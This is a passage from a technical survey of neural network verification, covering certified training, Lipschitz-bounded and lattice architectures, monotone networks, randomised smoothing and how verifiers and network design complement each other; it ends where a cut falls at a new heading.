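On Tiny ImageNet, tuning mattered about as much as the choice of method. SABR gained 12 to 13 points of ordinary accuracy and about 7 points of certified accuracy over its originally published results, with no change to the method. But MTL-IBP's lead over plain intervals grew slightly after tuning, from 8 to 9 points of certified accuracy.

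No method is best in every setting. At the two small radii, SABR tends to give the highest ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. The balance between ordinary and certified accuracy depends strongly on the coefficients τ and α, and also on whether the network is trained at a larger radius than the one used in the final test.

Cutting the verification time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the Pareto fronts unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, it reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend training networks to be quick to verify rather than raising time limits to obtain a few more proofs.

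Nearly all of these accuracies are probably somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues followed what they describe as common practice and chose their settings on the same test images used for the final score, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with separate validation images, the results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. They also trained each candidate only once during the search, so some networks on the fronts scored well by chance. The standard deviation across repeated runs was up to half a percentage point, which is as large as many of the differences between methods at 8/255.

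## Architectures that carry their own guarantee

Certified training makes a network easier to verify, but a verifier still has to produce each proof, which sometimes takes many minutes. A stricter redesign builds the property into the network's structure, so the proof takes little longer than running the network.

### A certificate from the margin

Suppose a classifier gives class i the score Fᵢ(x), and class c wins at x. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the difference between F_c and every other score F_j (a limit on how far it moves per unit of change in the input), then at any other input x′

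F_c(x′) − F_j(x′) ≥ F_c(x) − F_j(x) − L·‖x′ − x‖

Let m be the margin, the lead of class c over the runner-up at x. The right-hand side is at least m − L·‖x′ − x‖, which is positive when ‖x′ − x‖ < m/L, so no change smaller than m/L can alter the predicted class. If L is known in advance, one forward pass gives the margin and therefore the certified radius m/L.

Designers usually bound the change in the whole vector of scores rather than in each difference between scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the certificate in this form. In Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes), the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times as much as the vector, so for a network with Lipschitz constant 1, the certified radius at an input with margin m is m/√2.

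An example network gives one class a constant score of 2.5 and the other the score y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with no limits on the inputs. In Euclidean distance, y has Lipschitz constant 2. At x1 = x2 = 0 the margin is 2.5, so the certified radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25. This is exact, because the classes tie at x1 = 1.25, x2 = 0. At x1 = −1, x2 = 0 the margin and the certified radius are the same, but the nearest tie is 2.25 away. The certified radius is too small here because it is calculated from the steepest slope of y, and y is flat between x1 = −1 and x1 = 0 on the way to that tie.

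Networks made of standard layers such as ReLU and convolution also have Lipschitz constants, but computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, and the quick upper bounds are usually far too large to be useful. A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. In a plot by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary image classifier's margin fell from 10.2 at one photograph to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded classifier had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs both a known constant and training that produces large margins under that constant.

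### Constraining the layers

The Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. ReLU has constant 1. For Euclidean distance, a linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If every layer has constant 1, the network's constant is at most 1, at any depth.

The simplest method divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. But the rescaled matrix may still shrink changes in some directions. If ten layers each halve a change to the input, less than a thousandth of it reaches the output, and the margin shrinks with it. Most designers therefore aim for orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths. They can get one by training an unconstrained matrix θ and using exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal, as the weights.

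AOL (2022) instead rescales θ, dividing each column by the square root of a sum of absolute entries in θᵀθ. This guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1 for any θ. In the example network, the first layer has columns (1, 1) and (1, −1). AOL divides both by √2, and the resulting matrix happens to be exactly orthogonal.

SLL, from 2023, includes the activation function in the layer:

x − 2θD⁻¹·ReLU(θᵀx + b)

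Here D is a diagonal matrix of similar sums. With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes −|x|. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so a small change in the input changes the output by the same amount. A plain ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input, so it loses any changes among them. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz networks with residual layers of this kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. It is unknown whether this extends to functions with several outputs, such as a classifier with many classes.

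GloRo, from 2021, adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. If the artificial class wins, the network has no certificate at radius ε. Minimizing an ordinary training loss over the enlarged set of classes therefore rewards both large margins and a small L. LiResNet, from 2023, estimates a Lipschitz constant for each block of layers and penalizes the product of these constants.

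The newest design, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), keeps its matrices orthogonal throughout training by multiplying each one at every step by the exponential of a small update. Because the update is small, the first few terms of the power series usually approximate the exponential well enough. The errors build up, so after every pass through the training data *LipNeXt* replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

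Convolutions were the other obstacle. Hu and colleagues prove that a one-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85% to 62%.

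The certificate is sound only if the calculation of L is sound. GloRo and LiResNet use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much it grows. The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and others, who wrote a formally verified certifier and found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of digit images at a radius of 1.58, although more of the images had adversarial examples within that radius than a valid certificate would allow. Methods that approach the norm from above don't underestimate it when stopped early. LipNeXt has a related weakness, because low-precision arithmetic can leave its matrices slightly off orthogonal. If each of 32 layers stretched a vector by 0.1%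 too much, the true constant could be 3% higher than the certificate assumes.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues list results for AOL, SLL, LiResNet and LipNeXt, and for BRONet, a 2025 network that builds orthogonal convolutions in the frequency domain. The accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10, and all radii are Euclidean, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
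|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
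| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Extra data helped more than a better architecture. Training on additional images from a generative model raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12 percentage points. With such images, seven older ways of constraining the layers had certified accuracies within about two points of one another at every radius. Without the extra images, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt improved its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. More data may not help indefinitely. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%.

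These networks had long performed poorly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives ordinary accuracy first and certified accuracy second. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
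| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 8 points more than LiResNet. At 36/255, it leads the best earlier result, from BRONet, by only half a point despite having more than twenty times as many parameters, though BRONet had the benefit of generated images. It may matter more that these networks can now be scaled up at all. In tests on 400 of the classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose steadily from 22.9% to 30.0% as the layers became four times as wide. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers added only 0.6 points.

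### Why per-pixel changes are harder

Most of the verification results so far concern changes of up to ε in each pixel value, a bound on the ℓ∞ norm. A Euclidean certificate also covers some of these changes. If each of d values changes by at most ε, the Euclidean distance is at most ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a Euclidean radius of 108/255 covers a per-pixel radius of 108/(255·√3072), or about 1.95/255.

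By this arithmetic, the largest LipNeXt model certifies at least 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at almost 2/255, using one forward pass per image and no training for per-pixel changes. The original MTL-IBP network, which used interval-based certified training, reached 51.4% at 2/255 with a fast verifier and 63.2% with a complete one. LipNeXt's result is surprisingly good, even allowing for its generated training images and far larger number of parameters.

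The conversion is much less favourable for larger radii and larger images. Covering 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would require a Euclidean radius of 1.74, four times the largest in the table. A 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so a Euclidean radius of 1 covers only 0.66/255 per pixel, less than one step of brightness.

One could instead bound each layer directly in the per-pixel norm, but the product of the layers' constants is then usually loose. In the example network, that product is 4, as shown earlier, although the exact constant is 2. In Euclidean distance, each of the network's two linear layers has constant √2, and the product, 2, is exact. Orthogonal matrices can mix the inputs without changing Euclidean lengths, but the only matrices that preserve all per-pixel distances are those that reorder the values and flip signs. A network cannot learn much with those, so some designs,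 such as SortNet, replace the usual weighted sums with other operations.

### Two-level lattice networks

In a two-level lattice network, the first layer computes N linear functions of the input. The network then takes the minimum within each of M groups of these functions, and the maximum of those minima. Every ReLU network computes a function that this form can express. The example network becomes

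y = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1)

with one linear function in each group. To verify y ≤ 2.5, one checks whether any of the four functions can exceed 2.5 on the input box. These are the four cases of the proof by hand, but the solver no longer has to find them by splitting neurons, because the architecture lists them.

*Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) turned this into a dedicated verifier. The output exceeds an upper bound b only if all the linear functions in some group exceed b at the same input, so checking the bound takes one main linear program per group. Lower bounds are harder because the output falls below the bound a only if every group contains at least one function that is below a at that input. With two functions in each of M groups, there are 2^M ways to choose one from each.

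Geometry rules out most of these combinations. Each linear function equals a along a flat boundary, and N such boundaries can cut a space of n dimensions into only a limited number of regions. For 64 functions of two inputs, the limit is 2,081 regions, compared with 2^64 combinations. Within a region, each function stays either above a or below it, so FastBATLLNN checks the regions one by one. For a fixed number of inputs, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. It can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For 64 functions of 15 inputs, the limit is about 2 × 10^14 regions.

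Ferlez and colleagues compared FastBATLLNN with three general verifiers on 240 networks with two inputs and up to 16,384 neurons. FastBATLLNN settled all 240 problems in 17 seconds in total. With five minutes per problem, nnenum settled 193, PeregriNN 186 and α,β-CROWN 153. The general verifiers were at a disadvantage because they couldn't read the lattice structure, so they received a padded version with many zero weights. The tests also ran on ordinary processor cores, where α,β-CROWN loses much of its speed. The networks were random rather than trained for a task. In a separate test with up to 30 inputs, FastBATLLNN never ran out of time, but Ferlez and colleagues suspected that their random networks stopped getting harder.

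General verifiers have since caught up on a subset of these problems. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports that FastBATLLNN and α,β-CROWN both solved all 32 lattice problems, though α,β-CROWN was slower. Ladner and colleagues report that five general verifiers solved all 32 in 2026. FastBATLLNN did not enter that year, so the 2026 results don't show how much of its speed advantage remains.

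The bigger doubt is about the size of the networks. An ordinary network needs only k neurons to compute ReLU(x1) + … + ReLU(xk), but the function has 2^k linear pieces, about a million for 20 inputs, and a lattice network has to list them all. Ferlez and colleagues set aside the overhead of converting ordinary networks and pointed to methods for designing controllers as lattice networks from the start. Designing them this way is plausible for controllers with a few inputs, but not for image classifiers.

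### Monotone networks

Some outputs should move in only one direction as an input rises, a property called monotonicity. For example, a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part should not predict a longer life when the measured damage increases. Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark to the verification competition that includes local versions of monotonicity along with other properties. Checking monotonicity on an ordinary network generally means comparing the outputs for two inputs at once.

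A designer can guarantee that a network is monotonic by ruling out negative weights. This works for ReLU networks, as described in the section on certified training, and for any other activation function that never decreases. Two forward passes then give exact bounds on an output over an input box, because the minimum is at the corner where all inputs are lowest and the maximum is at the corner where all are highest.

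This design is too restrictive for many tasks. With ReLUs and no negative weights, the output's slope can never decrease as the inputs rise, so the network cannot represent a quantity that rises and then levels off. A lattice network whose linear functions all have non-negative slopes is also monotone and can level off, as min(1, max(0, x)) does. A Lipschitz bound can also guarantee monotonicity. If a network g changes by at most L per unit of x1, then g(x) + L·x1 never falls when x1 rises, and the other inputs remain unrestricted.

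Networks trained without such a constraint are unlikely to be monotone. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu networks, and four verifiers found a counterexample to every one.

A network that is monotone by construction may not be monotone when it runs on a computer. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which always increases in exact arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, its value falls slightly, from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at 15.000003.

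### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no special architecture. It takes any classifier f, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, and returns the class that f predicts most often. The result is a new classifier g. Let p_A be the probability that f predicts the most common class under noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g's prediction cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

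(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 1.16.

This is the same margin certificate as before. Averaging over noise smooths any f, however erratic, enough that Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. The difference between two of these values has constant at most 2/σ, and dividing the margin by that constant gives the formula. The Lipschitz bound comes from the noise instead of the weights, so smoothing needs no access to the network's interior, and the number of neurons affects only the time per forward pass. Researchers could therefore apply it to ImageNet classifiers early on.

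The guarantee covers only g, so a developer who certifies g but deploys f has proved nothing about the deployed system. The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network. The method instead uses samples to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. The number of samples therefore limits the radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, the method can certify a radius of at most about 2.5σ at that confidence. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 3.8σ. More noise increases the radius but makes the images harder to classify.

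Hu and colleagues object that certification takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, so most evaluations cover no more than 1,000 test images. They also consider even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate unacceptable where security is critical. That standard seems too strict if the alternative is a deterministic certificate from code that may have bugs, as GloRo's did. The amount of computation is a stronger objection, especially for a system that has to react quickly.

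Most classifiers cope badly with noisy images, so denoised smoothing removes most of the noise before classification. This lets developers use existing classifiers. Later versions remove the noise with diffusion models, which are also used to generate images. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that at high noise levels the cleaned image can look unlike anything the classifier was trained on. This is because the cleaned image equals the original plus the noise level σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise. They searched for the noise that misled the classifier most and trained the classifier on the results. This raised certified accuracy on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it means that an existing classifier needs further training before use.

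Smoothing does not solve the per-pixel problem either. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the best per-pixel certificates from smoothing are converted from Euclidean ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes the resulting radii as inherently small for theoretical reasons.

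### The property is fixed in advance

All these methods require the designer to choose what kind of property to verify before building or training the system. A Lipschitz-bounded classifier certifies that small changes to an input won't change its classification, but that certificate cannot show that a collision avoidance network gives the right advice when an intruder approaches from the left. A monotone network guarantees only the direction in which its output responds to a change in input. The dedicated verifiers are just as specialised. FastBATLLNN's developers wrote in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) that it could compete on only one benchmark.

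People often get specifications wrong at first. When Reluplex refuted one ACAS Xu property on 35 networks, the researchers decided that the property had been too strict. Because they were using a general verifier, they could drop it. If they had built the property into the architecture, they would have had to redesign and retrain the networks to remove it, and they might never have noticed the mistake.

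The architecture of a lattice network fixes the form of its function but hardly restricts what it can compute. FastBATLLNN, a verifier for these networks by Ferlez and colleagues, accepts any input region with flat sides and any range for each output, and the user can choose both after training. Several such ranges together can approximate a more complicated requirement.

The best defence of Lipschitz-bounded networks is that the same bound has many uses. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies it to networks that label every pixel of an image. Brau and colleagues describe a version for text that measures distance by the number of edits, and one for audio circuits, where the bound guarantees that an iterative calculation converges. The bound can also help prove properties that nobody had in mind during training. For example, if a score is 1,200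 at the centre of a region and can change by at most 200 within it, the score stays below 1,500 there. Covering a large input set may take many such regions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method works for a controller with five inputs but not for a camera image.

A network with a built-in guarantee can also be checked for other properties with a general verifier. The objection applies in part to certified training too, which commits the designer to a norm and a radius. Such a commitment is most reasonable when the requirement is simple and unlikely to change, such as monotonicity in a damage measurement. ACAS Xu had ten properties, mostly about particular encounters between aircraft, and none of the designs described here would have guaranteed all ten.

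## Whether the two routes add up or replace each other

A network designed to guarantee one property still needs a general verifier for every other property, so developers will probably combine the two routes. Kuper and colleagues claim that the routes complement each other. This claim has a weaker and a stronger reading, which some notation can make precise.

### Weak and strong complementarity

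Let C(s, n) be the share of a fixed set of properties that solver s settles on network n within a fixed time. Take a solver s₁ and a better one s₂, an ordinary network n₁ and a redesigned one n₂. The routes are complementary in the weak sense if improving either the solver or the network raises C. They are complementary in the strong sense if the better solver gains more on the redesigned network than on the ordinary one:

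C(s₂, n₂) − C(s₁, n₂) > C(s₂, n₁) − C(s₁, n₁)

If a better solver improves verification less on a redesigned network than on an ordinary one, the two routes are substitutes, because both provide some of the same improvement. If it helps both networks equally, the gains from the two routes add up. If it helps the redesigned network more, rearranging the same comparison shows that the redesign also helps more with the better solver than with the old one.

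Whether the two routes add up or replace each other can depend on the choice of solvers, as the running example shows. The properties are again y ≤ 2.5 for the original network and y ≤ 6.5 for the shifted version, which adds 2 to each hidden neuron's input.

| Solver | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | not settled (bound 4) | not settled (bound 8) |
| CROWN, without splitting | not settled (bound 3) | proved (bound 6) |
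| Branch and bound | proved | proved |

Going from intervals to CROWN helps only on the shifted network, so the two routes are strong complements for that step. Going from CROWN to branch and bound helps only on the original network, so they are substitutes for that step. Going directly from intervals to branch and bound helps equally on both networks.

A real test needs the same four measurements on many properties, with the same images, radius, time limit and hardware. The networks should also have similar ordinary accuracy. Otherwise a useless network could score best. For example, a network that gives every image the same class is trivially robust, and any verifier can settle every property of it.

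Studies should count proofs and counterexamples separately, because retraining a network also changes how robust it really is. Most published studies report certified accuracy, which counts only proofs for correctly classified images. This measure is adequate for comparing two verifiers on one network, but less so for comparing two networks.

### The ordinary network

Measurements of a strong solver on an ordinary network are the hardest to find, since researchers seldom spend days of computing on proofs they expect to fail. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark study by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, includes a digit classifier trained only with adversarial training. At a radius of 0.1, an attack failed on 98.97% of the test images, so the network is probably robust on most of them. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images and did not prove the network robust on any of them.

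Ten images are a small sample, and a verifier that could prove 26% of all images would still fail on ten in a row about one time in twenty. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which introduced MTL-IBP, reports much higher rates with certified training. On its digit classifier at the same radius, intervals alone proved 96.67% of the images, and branch and bound proved 98.38%. Even starting from 26%, the redesign added more than 70 percentage points, while the better solver added less than two.

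Strictly speaking, the two studies together suggest that the two routes strongly complement each other, since the better solver gained 1.7 points on the redesigned network and apparently nothing on the ordinary one, but that gain is too small to matter much.

Whether the two routes replace each other also depends on the size of the network. On CNN-A-Adv, a small adversarially trained digit classifier, Zhou and colleagues reached a verified accuracy within half a percentage point of the upper limit set by attacks. A redesign for easier proofs could have added little more, so the two routes were substitutes there. On larger networks with ordinary or adversarial training, solvers often prove too little to replace a redesign.

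### The same certified network, three verifiers

*Expressive Losses* also reports how many proofs each of three levels of verification produced on each trained MTL-IBP network. The fast check computes interval bounds and then runs CROWN. The full check adds branch and bound, with up to 30 minutes per image, though outside the digit tests it could stop early when a proof looked unlikely. The coefficient α weights the interval loss in training.

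| Task and radius | α | Intervals | Intervals and CROWN | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 0.01 | 96.67% | 97.17% | 98.38% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 0.08 | 92.45% | 92.45% | 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.004 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 0.05 | 1.41% | 10.87% | 12.13% |

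On the CIFAR-10 network for 8/255, interval bounds prove nearly everything that any of the verifiers can, and CROWN adds no further proofs. On the CIFAR-10 network for 2/255, interval bounds prove nothing, although they were part of the training loss, and nearly a fifth of the proofs need branch and bound.

The size of α explains only part of this pattern. The digit classifier for radius 0.1 also has a small α, yet interval bounds verify almost all its images. Digits are an easier task, and that network was trained at twice the radius used in the test. A cleaner comparison would keep the task and radius fixed and vary only how strongly training forces the intervals to be narrow.

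### From heavy to light regularisation

*Certified Training* (2022), the paper that introduced SABR, reports such an experiment. SABR's small box is τ times as wide as the full one, so τ = 1 gives ordinary interval training and a smaller τ regularises the network less. The experiment used values of τ from 1 down to 0.0125 and checked each network on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with three verifiers: interval bounds, DeepPoly (which uses linear bounds much like CROWN's) and MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that bounds groups of neurons jointly.

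With τ = 1, the three verifiers verified about the same number of images. As τ fell, ordinary accuracy rose, but the number of interval proofs dropped quickly and the number of DeepPoly proofs dropped more slowly. Only MN-BaB benefited from the more accurate networks. Its certified accuracy rose at first, then fell once the regularisation was too light even for branch and bound. The pattern was the same at both radii, and stronger in a narrower network.

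The number of unstable neurons may explain this. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, interval bounds classed 1.18% of the neurons as unstable in the interval-trained network, 3.67% in the SABR network and 65.5% in an adversarially trained one. A solver therefore has few neurons to split in the interval-trained network and far too many in the adversarially trained one. Interval bounds overestimate instability, probably most in the adversarially trained network, but hardly by enough to change the order.

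*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) repeats the test with STAPS, a method that combines SABR with adversarial training on the later layers. Lighter regularisation again loosened the bounds and raised both ordinary accuracy and the accuracy certified with MN-BaB. The trend was weaker than in the SABR experiment because the heaviest setting of STAPS is SABR rather than plain interval training.

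Kaulen and colleagues retrained published CIFAR-10 configurations with one codebase, which allows a comparison across training methods. They checked the networks with CROWN and with an attack. A better verifier could raise the share of inputs verified as robust by at most the difference between the share CROWN verified and the share that withstood the attack.

| Radius and training | Ordinary accuracy | Proved by CROWN | Not broken by attack | Room for a better solver |
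|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2/255** | | | | |
| Intervals | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.29 points |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 53.97% | 57.82% | 3.85 points |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% | 17.77 points |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.67 points |
| **8/255** | | | | |
| Intervals | 48.04% | 33.63% | 36.93% | 3.30 points |
| CROWN-IBP | 46.83% | 33.13% | 35.68% | 2.55 points |
| SABR | 51.67% | 34.47% | 38.77% | 4.30 points |
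| MTL-IBP | 54.34% | 32.33% | 38.06% | 5.73 points |

At 2/255, plain interval training has higher certified accuracy than the newer methods SABR and MTL-IBP when CROWN is the only verifier, but lower when branch and bound is used. The published certified accuracies of SABR and MTL-IBP are about 63%, which is more than the interval-trained network could reach even with a perfect verifier.

Whether the two routes add up or replace each other depends on how strongly training regularises the network. On networks of this size, they complement each other as training moves from adversarial to light certified, because the solver can prove little until training has removed most of the unstable neurons. They become substitutes as certified training gets heavier, because narrow intervals then prove properties that would otherwise need branch and bound.

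A stronger solver is then useful mostly because it lets developers regularise less. At 2/255, moving from interval training to MTL-IBP raised certified accuracy and also raised ordinary accuracy by almost 13 points. Without branch and bound, certified accuracy would have appeared to fall by three points.

Lighter regularisation makes the proofs slower. Kaulen and colleagues report that at 2/255, their re-tuned networks took an average of 47 seconds per image to verify when trained with MTL-IBP and 52 with SABR, but 7 with interval training. At 8/255, all four methods averaged between 9 and 16 seconds.

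The choice of verifier can also change which settings look best within one method. Kaulen and colleagues compared how CROWN and a complete verifier ranked the best networks from each method. For MTL-IBP, the correlation between the two rankings (1 means identical) was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255. A developer who used CROWN to choose among the 2/255 networks could easily pick the wrong one. The 0.33 is based on ten networks, all of which had already done well under fast verification.

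Some researchers have designed training for a strong solver from the start. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) presents IBP-R, which runs attacks over a larger box than the target and penalises the area of the triangle around each unstable neuron. The aim is a network that branch and bound can verify, even if intervals alone cannot. According to the comparison in *Certified Training*, IBP-R reached a certified accuracy of 61.97% at 2/255, against 52.85% for interval training. At 8/255 it reached 27.87%, against 34.97%, so the solvers of 2022 could not make up for the lighter regularisation at the larger radius.

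### Is the solver now the bottleneck?

Konstantin Kaulen, the lead author of the re-tuning study, also proposed the 2026 competition benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, which uses six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues publish unusually complete figures for it in the competition report. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the time-outs to the certified accuracy, which shows what the certified accuracy would be if every image that timed out were robust.

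| Task and network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time-outs | Highest possible certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) | 35.92% |
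| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) | 32.36% |

Of the 60,000 verification tasks, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out, and these alone used more than 830 hours of computing. Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming "a major computational bottleneck" for certifiably robust networks, since better training is of limited use if the proofs take too much computing.

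The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 is the best evidence for this. It has higher ordinary accuracy than the narrower one but certifies almost six points fewer images. Images on which α,β-CROWN timed out make up more than half of the gap between the wide network's ordinary and certified accuracy. If all of them were robust, its certified accuracy would be two points higher than the narrower network's. The wide network may therefore be an improvement that the solver cannot verify.

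The claim does not hold at 8/255, where a perfect solver could add at most 1.34 points. By subtraction, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for about 20% of all test images on the standard network and 22% on the wide one, and no solver can prove those images robust. Progress at this radius has to come from training or architecture. On Tiny ImageNet, the possible gain from a better solver is in between, at two to four points, and ordinary accuracy is only about 42%.

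The purpose of the proofs also matters. Researchers comparing training methods can largely avoid slow verification. Shorter time limits were enough on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny ImageNet Kaulen and colleagues needed only 250 seconds per image, which cut the total time for SABR from 888 hours to 445. A developer who wants as many guarantees as possible on one finished network can still get extra proofs from long searches.

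Kaulen's two proposals conflict. The benchmark is meant to encourage faster solvers, while the re-tuning study calls for training methods that produce networks that can be verified with less computation. Such training would bring back some of the regularisation that stronger solvers had made unnecessary. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many points of accuracy the networks lose, and the figures above suggest that the loss at 2/255 could be large.

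### A verifier inside the training loop

Researchers doing certified training for images already use bounds from verifiers during training, but usually run branch and bound only afterwards. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) moved the branching into training. Their method, CT-BaB, trains controllers that provably bring a system, such as a hovering drone, back to its resting state.

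The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. V is itself a neural network, trained together with the controller. Let x be the current state and x′ the next one. The verifier has to show that for every x in a given box with V(x) < ρ,

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

and that x′ is also in the box. Here κ is a small positive constant, so the energy falls by at least a fixed proportion at every step. Every path that starts where V(x) < ρ then ends at the resting state. That set of starting points is called the region of attraction.

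Earlier methods searched for states that violated the condition and trained on those. This removes the counterexamples that the search finds, but does nothing to tighten the bounds that a verifier will compute later. CT-BaB works as follows:

1. Cut the whole box of states into smaller boxes.
2. Compute a linear upper bound on the violation in each one, and train the networks to lower it. A second term in the loss penalises violations that an attack finds.
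3. After each pass through the boxes, halve those that are still unproved, along whichever input gives the lowest loss.
4. When training ends, give the final set of boxes to α,β-CROWN as the starting point for the full proof.

The loss also needs a term that rewards a large region of attraction. Without it, training could satisfy the condition by making V large almost everywhere, which would leave hardly any states to verify.

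On a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor whose controller sees the full state, verification time fell from 1.1 hours with the best earlier method to 49 seconds, and the region of attraction was 16 times as large. In a harder version, where the controller must estimate the state from measurements, the time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and the region was 164 times as large. Faster verification came with a much larger guaranteed region here, whereas on images it usually comes with lower accuracy.

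The speedup comes both from networks that are easier to verify and from starting α,β-CROWN with boxes already chosen during training. The main comparison does not separate these two effects. It also uses only a strong solver, so it shows that redesigning the networks still helps with such a solver, but not whether it helps more than it would with a weak one.

CT-BaB depends on splitting the input space into smaller boxes, so it suits systems with few inputs and not image classifiers. Even a rough relaxation is nearly exact on a small enough box, which may be why linear bounds train well here, although they often do worse than intervals on images. Shi and colleagues designed the method to be general, and in principle it could train a collision avoidance network on a property like those of ACAS Xu.

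### Fitting a network to one verifier

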